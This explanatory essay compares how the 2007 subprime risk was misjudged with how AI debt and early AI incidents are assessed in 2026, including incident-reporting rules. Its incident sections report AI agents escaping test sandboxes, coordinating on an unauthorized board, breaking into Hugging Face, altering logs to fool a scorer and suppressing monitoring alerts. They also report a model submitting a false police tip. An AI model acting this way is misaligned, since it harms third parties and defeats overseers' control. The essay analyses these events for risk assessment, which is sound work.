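Comparing famous cases can mislead, because people forget most shocks that fade. Suppose there are 50 financial scares over several decades, officials call each one contained, and they are right 47 times. Someone who studies only the three crises will conclude that "contained" is a sign of disaster, although officials who say it are right 94 percent of the time. The forecast can still be a poor guide to policy. If each of the three crises costs $5 trillion and the other scares cost nothing, the average cost of a scare is $300 billion. Rescues also make it harder to decide which scares were contained. Calomiris listed 1998 among the disturbances from which the economy had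 recovered quickly, but that year the New York Fed brought banks together to rescue a large hedge fund.

### Measuring forced sales

Adding up direct exposures cannot distinguish Archegos from Silicon Valley Bank. One alternative is a stress test with forced sales, such as the one in *Vulnerable Banks* (2015), by Robin Greenwood, Augustin Landier and David Thesmar. The tester lowers the price of some assets and calculates what each firm loses. In the test, firms left with too much debt for their equity sell assets until their leverage returns to its earlier level. The tester then estimates how far those sales push prices down and how much more everyone who still owns the assets loses.

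Suppose ten funds each own $100 billion of the same bonds and have $10 billion of equity. The bonds lose 1 percent, which costs the funds $10 billion in total. Each has $99 billion of bonds and $9 billion of equity left, and must sell $9 billion of bonds to bring its leverage back to 10. They sell $90 billion altogether and keep $900 billion. The further loss depends on how far prices fall when they sell:

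| Price fall for each $100 billion sold | Price fall from these sales | Further loss on bonds kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.18% | $1.6 billion |
| 1% | 0.9% | $8.1 billion |
| 3% | 2.7% | $24.3 billion |

Pension funds with no debt would sell nothing, and the further loss would be zero, although a table of exposures would look the same.

The test's main weakness is the first column, the effect of sales on prices. Testers estimate it from ordinary trading, but in a panic buyers disappear and the same sale can move prices many times as far. In the example, changing this estimate alone changes the further loss by a factor of 15. The test also requires data on who owns what, which regulators often don't have, and an assumption about how firms react. A simple version leaves out lenders who withdraw before the firm has lost anything, as many buyers of commercial paper did in 2007.

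Central banks now publish estimates of this kind. The European Central Bank (ECB) simulated a severe shock to private credit, meaning loans to companies from investment funds and other non-bank lenders. It found "limited" direct losses for euro-area institutions but larger losses from the wider effects, especially for insurers and pension funds, according to the Financial Times' *ECB says private-credit fuelled AI boom poses risk to financial system*. The scenario included a sell-off in shares and high-yield bonds, so the result estimates the losses if the trouble spread and is a poor guide to how likely that is.

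### The 2026 debate on AI debt

In November 2026 central banks had to make a similar judgment about the financing of AI data centers. Typically, a technology company signs a long lease on an unfinished data center, and the developer borrows against the promised rent. Under American accounting rules, the company does not record the lease as a liability until it starts using the building.

By the ECB's count, eight companies, including Microsoft, Amazon and the AI developer Anthropic, had more than $4 trillion of off-balance-sheet commitments in mid-2026, well above their recorded liabilities. Lichtenberg (2026), in *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*, compares this with December 2007, when Citigroup said it would take $49 billion of assets from its structured investment vehicles back onto its books. If AI profits disappoint, the ECB expects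 a slower process in which the debt moves onto the companies' balance sheets and their credit ratings fall.

In a separate count using different companies and methods, the Federal Reserve found more than $3 trillion at seven companies. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that this includes over $1 trillion of leases that have not begun and over $2 trillion of guarantees and contracts that the companies must pay for whether or not they use what they ordered. The Federal Reserve warns that the total is "not directly comparable" with debt, partly because it counts a dollar due in 15 years the same as a dollar due tomorrow. In *How to Read an AI Headline*, the consultancy Cape Fear Advisors (2026) rebuilt the figure from company filings and found that most of it was the companies' own leases and orders, while only about 4 percent was guarantees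 for other companies.

These counts are useful, and in 2007 nobody had a comparable total for what banks had promised to commercial paper programs. But the counts do not separate a promise to pay rent for 20 years from a promise to buy $25 billion of paper next week, which is much more dangerous.

Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Barack Obama, focuses on how mortgage investments were funded instead of the size of the losses. In *Nervous Lenders Are Safe Lenders*, Furman (2026) argues that the house price bust alone would have caused a nasty fall in homebuilding, but it became a financial crisis because firms with leverage of 30 or 40 had used supposedly safe mortgage securities as collateral for overnight loans. He thinks an AI bust could cost investors a lot of money but probably would not become another 2008. Business development companies, the funds that make many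 private credit loans, have about one dollar of debt for each dollar of equity, so their leverage is about 2, and a 10 percent loss on their loans would cost them only a fifth of their equity. Their debts also fall due on a schedule closer to that of their loans.

The ECB makes a similar distinction. According to Ara's *The ECB warns of the AI bubble*, American private credit is about as large in dollars as the subprime market was in 2006, and about half as large relative to the economy. Comparing size alone would repeat the reasoning of 2007, but the ECB adds that private credit has little leverage and mostly long-term funding. Slok (2026), in a paper for the ECB's annual forum, also argues that long-term money from pension funds and insurers reduces the risk of a run. Torsten Slok works for Apollo, a large private credit firm, so he has an interest in that conclusion. He assumes that a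 data center lasts 20 years, but the ECB lists loans that outlast the assets they financed among the similarities to 2008. A loan on equipment that wears out early can lose money, but early wear does not let the lender demand immediate repayment.

Furman is also reassured that everyone is so worried. CoreWeave, which borrows to buy AI chips and rents them out, issued bonds paying 9.6 percent that now trade at a yield of about 15 percent. When the Federal Reserve surveyed 23 people in finance that autumn, 87 percent named AI as a salient risk, up from 50 percent in May. Investors who demand a 15 percent yield have allowed for losses, which buyers of AAA mortgage securities had not done.

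This is the weaker half of Furman's argument. Nervous lenders are safe if they have already lent at a high rate for many years. If they can withdraw their money, their nervousness can start a run. Nervousness also makes existing problems worse. If CoreWeave has to pay 15 percent on new debt, each $1 billion costs it $150 million a year instead of $96 million.

His account of low leverage may also be incomplete. Tobias Adrian of the International Monetary Fund worries that there is "leverage by the borrowers and there's leverage by the investors," according to ChannelNews' *AI boom sparks warning from top economists as financial risks mount*. If an investor borrows half the money to buy shares in a fund with leverage of 2, and the fund's loans lose 10 percent, the investor loses 40 percent of their own money. The largest American bank holding companies have close to $1 trillion of exposure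 to technology companies, data-center developers, private credit vehicles and utilities. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that even banks with little direct exposure to AI could suffer losses through their links with other financial firms.

Furman grants that the risks are growing. In 2024, the five biggest spenders on AI invested about half the cash their businesses generated. Over the latest four quarters, they invested 95 percent of it. New borrowing paid for about 9 percent of their investment in 2024 and about a third in the year to mid-2026.

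Officials are also asking different questions than they did in 2007. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, warned that sell-offs can get worse when "it is hard to know where risk resides." Kevin Warsh, who tried in March 2007 to imagine how subprime could cause a credit crunch, now chairs the Federal Reserve. Its staff have begun to model an AI disappointment. According to *美联储重磅报告* (Fan, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Federal Reserve's November report, hedge funds' leverage is the highest since the data began in 2013, but the risk of lenders withdrawing is moderate. Investors have been taking more money out of business development companies than they put in, and some of these funds have limited withdrawals. The limits protect a fund from having to sell its loans in a hurry, but investors who need cash may have to sell something else.

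## Judging early AI incidents by their immediate damage

In 2026, AI systems broke into other organizations' computers and acted on real websites without permission. The measurable harm was small, but the danger could still be large, as it was when officials concluded in 2007 that subprime losses posed little danger.

### The comparison

Measuring an AI incident by its direct harm, such as stolen data or days of repair work, is like measuring the subprime problem in 2007 by direct exposure to the mortgages. Both totals can be accurate and still be incomplete. Direct exposure left out leverage, short-term lenders and promises of support, while direct harm leaves out how many other copies of the AI system would have done the same thing, what they can access, and whether anyone would notice in time.

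The mistake in both cases is to infer from "this did little damage" that "this kind of thing can do only a little damage." Officials made it in 2007 by relying on a loss estimate, and a reader of an incident report can make it by relying on a list of affected servers. The parallel is limited, though. Subprime losses spread from one firm to another, while an AI incident that has ended usually does no further harm, so it matters mainly as evidence about the next one.

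AI companies, outside investigators and the state of California have all argued publicly that AI incidents matter for what they reveal. They base this argument on the incidents themselves. The comparison with subprime is an inference, as is any claim that a particular part of the 2007 crisis corresponds to a part of the AI industry.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could attack software, using a very hard test called ExploitGym. Each attempt used a separate agent, a model that uses software tools to work through a task in many steps. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and offline, but hundreds of them made contact with each other, got onto the internet and spent several days breaking into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and data.

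The direct damage was modest. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports unauthorized access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. It reports no evidence of tampering with the public models. The company was still checking whether the break-in had affected customers' data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and copied some private test data into a public dataset. Agents also took control of one of OpenAI's research clusters, but OpenAI's customer data and products were not affected.

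The investigators' findings were more alarming. Two employees of METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' records. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 700 of those agents joined the attack. Of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, more than 90 percent quickly took part.

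The agents' written reasoning suggests that they went into Hugging Face mainly to find out how the automatic scorer worked, not to steal the test's answers, as early news reports said. It had taken them only hours to find a way to produce the answers without solving the tasks, but they expected the scorer to reject any answer that came from cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check for cheating, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

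OpenAI also found that the trouble was concentrated in the hardest tasks. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any of its models, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents with an impossible task and a very large reasoning budget rarely gave up.

None of this appears in a total of the damage. If a single agent had taken the same data on a human's instructions, Hugging Face would have needed to make the same repairs, but the event would have been much less worrying.

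Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. One OpenAI team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how much the agents were communicating. According to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. Two days later, an alert led OpenAI to its own agents, and it publicly took responsibility on 21 July.

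OpenAI later concluded that its current monitoring system, which reads models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI had not been running such monitors on these evaluations. The test favored the monitors, because OpenAI already knew what it was looking for. The outside investigators could not determine whether OpenAI was right, because they looked mostly at the week of 7 to 13 July, and their agreement with OpenAI did not cover the extent of the break-in or whether the company's fixes would work.

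OpenAI's response was large relative to the direct damage the incident caused. It locked away the model most responsible, paused some training of models meant for release, and was still holding back its largest planned training run in late August. It now requires monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning in all training and evaluation that gives them tools. When an alert of the highest severity comes in, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

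The company called the incident a "warning shot," meaning evidence that capable agents without proper safeguards can now take dangerous actions that no human directed. It added that many other models, including open-source ones, would soon be as capable. That is probably true, but saying so also makes the incident look like the whole industry's problem.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face hack. He called the attack "the predictable result" of a culture that puts growth ahead of safety, and "only one of 80 known incidents," according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). The state also considers it "entirely foreseeable," according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026). *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports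 Bonta's argument that the company is a public nuisance because its conduct could endanger critical infrastructure and the public. He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from that conduct. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified.

The lawsuit therefore rests much more on what could happen than on what Hugging Face lost. It also conflicts somewhat with the idea of a warning shot, because people learn something new from a warning and Bonta says OpenAI already knew. OpenAI partly supports him by conceding that some early signals should have brought a faster response. But seeing in May that agents were communicating is not the same as foreseeing that 700 of them would attack another company.

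### Anthropic's October report

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes events that did much less harm. In tests and in the company's own work, its Claude models ran commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and got past limits on data and web access. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies.

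Anthropic judged that the cases it had found so far had "minimal real-world impact." It also called the behavior significantly less severe than the break-ins it had reported in July and September. That second judgment was about what the models were doing, so Anthropic was not relying on the damage alone.

One of the forms was a tip line for unsolved murders. On 18 July, a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was assigned to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out, according to Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) describes how the model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip, posing as a person who might know something about the case. The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic told the police 81 days after the model sent the tip, on 7 October, according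 to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026).

The police objected partly because such cases involve real victims and grieving families, and partly because of the delay, which they called "unacceptable" (The Business Times, October 2026). The delay did no further harm because the tip sat in a spam folder. But if a detective had taken it seriously, the police could have spent almost twelve weeks following a lead without knowing that a machine had made it up. The late report also kept them from checking for similar tips.

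The main lesson is that a model tasked with trying things out on random live pages will sooner or later reach a form that a real person reads, and it can do so without planning to deceive the police. This explanation is inferred from the model's task. It makes the case less sinister than the one at Hugging Face, but it also suggests that the same setup would have produced more such submissions.

Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency involved. It also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. This precaution makes it harder to test a model that will work on the web. A company that judged the danger only by the immediate damage would have had little reason to take it.

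### What the reporting rules count

Whether anyone outside a company hears about such an event depends partly on how the law defines an incident. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers developers of frontier models, which it defines as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office. Four kinds of event qualify:

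- someone gains access to, changes or steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

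The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also be involved in the incident in one of a few listed ways, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

The July break-in involved a cyberattack of that kind but fell far short of those numbers. Only the rule on deception could plausibly apply, and even that is uncertain. Many agents tried to alter the records of their own actions, but they did it to fool the automatic scorer. Greenblatt (2026) writes in a short summary of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. A different episode in Bonta's complaint seems to fit the rule better. According to Boone, OpenAI reported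 in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

The European Union's AI Act counts an event as a serious incident only if it leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report these incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets reporting deadlines and adds serious cybersecurity breaches involving the model. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it is unclear how far it applies to a model that OpenAI never meant to release.

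The OECD, whose definitions many governments use, distinguishes an AI *incident*, which leads to harm, from an AI *hazard*, which could plausibly lead to an incident. A near miss is a hazard under these definitions.

| Rule | Harm needed | Near misses | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Death, injury or catastrophe, except for deception | Only deception of the developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
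| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Serious harm | Not counted | "Without undue delay" |
| EU code of practice | Serious harm or a serious cybersecurity breach | Only as background to a serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| OECD definitions | None for a hazard | Counted as hazards | None, since reporting is not required |

The binding rules therefore judge the severity of incidents mostly by the harm done. Their deadlines start when the company discovers the event or its model's part in it. OpenAI went public one day after it linked its agents to the Hugging Face incident, so it would have met any of these deadlines, even though its staff had seen warning signs in May. A company that monitors its models badly discovers fewer incidents to report and can report them later.

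A reasonable case for high thresholds is that agencies have few staff, and a rule covering every unexpected action by a model would bury them in trivial reports. According to The Decoder, METR has proposed a middle option in which companies would systematically log misbehavior and investigate the causes of the worst cases, including the model's motives and how training produced them. Ideally, independent researchers would do the investigating or at least review it. This would sort incidents by what they reveal, but someone would still have to decide which cases were the worst before knowing their causes.

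A coalition of state attorneys general has also demanded more openness from OpenAI. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says that the company "released" an experimental model in July. OpenAI says the main model was for internal use only. The difference matters because several rules apply mainly to models on the market.

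### Matching the parts

The AAA slices of CDOs looked safe as long as mortgage pools went bad separately. Copies of an AI model share the same weights, so a weakness in one is present in all, and they can fail together. If a company runs 1,000 copies and an average of ten fail separately each day, nearly every day brings between 2 and 20 failures, and the company soon knows what to expect. If all 1,000 instead fail together on one day in a hundred, the average is the same, but the company has about a 60 percent chance of seeing no failures in the first 50 days.

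There is some evidence of shared tendencies. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access on and the usual safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the exercise that affected real people and organizations. That is 21 percent, and if the runs were independent, the true rate for that exercise is probably between 11 and 35 percent, so the behavior was not a rare accident. But the model stayed in bounds in the other 34 runs, so copies with the same weights do not all behave alike. At OpenAI, too, some agents read the message board and declined to take part.

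In 2007 many banks had bought protection from AIG, so trouble at that one company threatened all of them. Some early AI incidents also involved a shared supplier, on a smaller scale. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four break-ins by Claude models, all in tests built by the same outside partner. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the partner's configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. A list of the damage to each victim would not have shown that all four incidents resulted from one supplier's error.

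The comparison is fairly good, but AIG owed money it could not pay, while Anthropic could stop using a faulty test setup as soon as it found the fault. A supplier that thousands of companies relied on every day would be harder to replace.

Buyers of commercial paper stopped buying partly because they expected others to stop. Similarly, agents on the message board joined the attack partly because others had already made progress on it, and each newcomer could add discoveries that made joining more useful. According to OpenAI, one agent paused because it recognized that it should not harm real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorization and continued.

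This is the closest parallel to a run, and the evidence for it is direct. However, that evidence comes from one company's test, in which one unusually persistent model produced most of the activity and many agents had the same reason to cheat. Greenblatt attributes only about 5 percent of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now public. In each of the four Anthropic incidents, a single copy acted alone and never tried to coordinate with others. The July case shows that agents can draw each other into an attack, but not how often they would do so in ordinary work.

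In 2007, nobody had a list of the banks that would have to buy back commercial paper. An AI equivalent would be a list of the hospitals, banks and agencies that rely on a particular model, directly or through contractors, and what the model is allowed to do at each. Neither case shows whether such hidden reliance would turn a small failure into a large one.

The cases do show that events can stay hidden. Anthropic's first search of its records missed a January break-in, which it found only while preparing files for METR. Bonta alleges that the true extent of OpenAI's violations is unknown because the company lacks transparency. But hidden events are a different problem from not knowing who would suffer if something happened. This match depends more on inference than the other three.

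### Where the comparison breaks down

Anyone with a bank's balance sheet can calculate how much in assets it must shed after a loss to restore its leverage. AI incidents have no equity ratio and therefore no comparable multiplier, and AI companies' debt does not provide one.

Multiplying the failure rate from a hacking exercise by the number of AI runs would not give a reliable estimate of total failures, because most runs would be doing something else. Suppose one run in five goes wrong in such an exercise without safeguards, and safeguards cut the rate a hundredfold, to one in 500. At that rate, a million runs a day would produce 2,000 failures. A cut that large is plausible because OpenAI found that the instructions and controls around its public ChatGPT product can reduce the tendency to compromise infrastructure by more than a hundredfold on ExploitGym.

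The incident rate in Anthropic's searches depended heavily on which transcripts it counted. It first found three break-ins in about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests, or one in 47,000. It then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found the same three, a fourth it had missed, and no others as bad. That rate is one in 120 million, about 2,500 times lower. Neither rate measures how often a model would misbehave in a bank. The wider search could also have missed cases, because it relied on software to pick out 9.2 million transcripts and on Claude to review them.

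Small AI incidents are also more important than the comparison with subprime suggests, because an AI model has tendencies that can appear in new settings. A mortgage default reveals something about the borrower and the lender's standards, but the mortgage itself has no such tendencies. OpenAI found that severe forms of unauthorized communication between agents became more common during a training run that contributed to the July model. Training also rewarded some complex cheating. When Anthropic altered the transcript of one of its incidents to make it clearer that the target was real, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions. A harmless incident can therefore be better evidence of future risk than an expensive one that a human planned.

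The same fact also makes problems with AI easier to fix in some ways. A developer can retrain a model or withdraw every copy it runs, whereas nobody could have rewritten 7.5 million subprime mortgages in a week. This works only if the developer notices the problem and controls all the copies, and it loses that control once others have downloaded the model's weights.

Most small incidents may also stay small. Bonta cites 80 known incidents as a sign of a dangerous pattern, and they may be one, but if the Hugging Face attack was the worst of them, the other 79 were milder. Anthropic argues that its models' break-ins stayed narrow in scope because the models kept trying to solve their assigned exercises, and that such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use. Its October report slightly weakens the second claim because it includes unintended actions during the company's own use of Claude, but those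 were much milder.

### Two checks on alarm

In Bernanke's terms, a small incident may be a trigger, or it may only reveal a vulnerability. Two scares in the autumn of 2026 looked like triggers but, on the evidence so far, did much less damage than people feared.

On 21 October the developers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70 percent of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found the flaws with the help of OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (October 2026). News of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers using AI would exploit them before they were fixed. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy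 servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but there were no reports of mass attacks, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (October 2026).

Adding up direct exposure would have greatly overestimated the damage in this case, whereas in 2007 it led to an underestimate. Most of the web was potentially at risk, but the known damage was small. It is hard to say how much the precautions helped. The flaws may have been harder to exploit at scale than people feared, or the fixes and closures may have come just in time.

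Three weeks later, between 11 and 17 November, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. According to the Associated Press story *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (November 2026), the government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them, and Microsoft said AI had not caused its own. The problem had seemed to be spreading because so many systems failed within a week.

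The one indirect connection was that organizations were hurrying to repair flaws that AI had found, and hurried repairs can break things. The US director of national intelligence blamed the National Security Agency's outage on this kind of patching.
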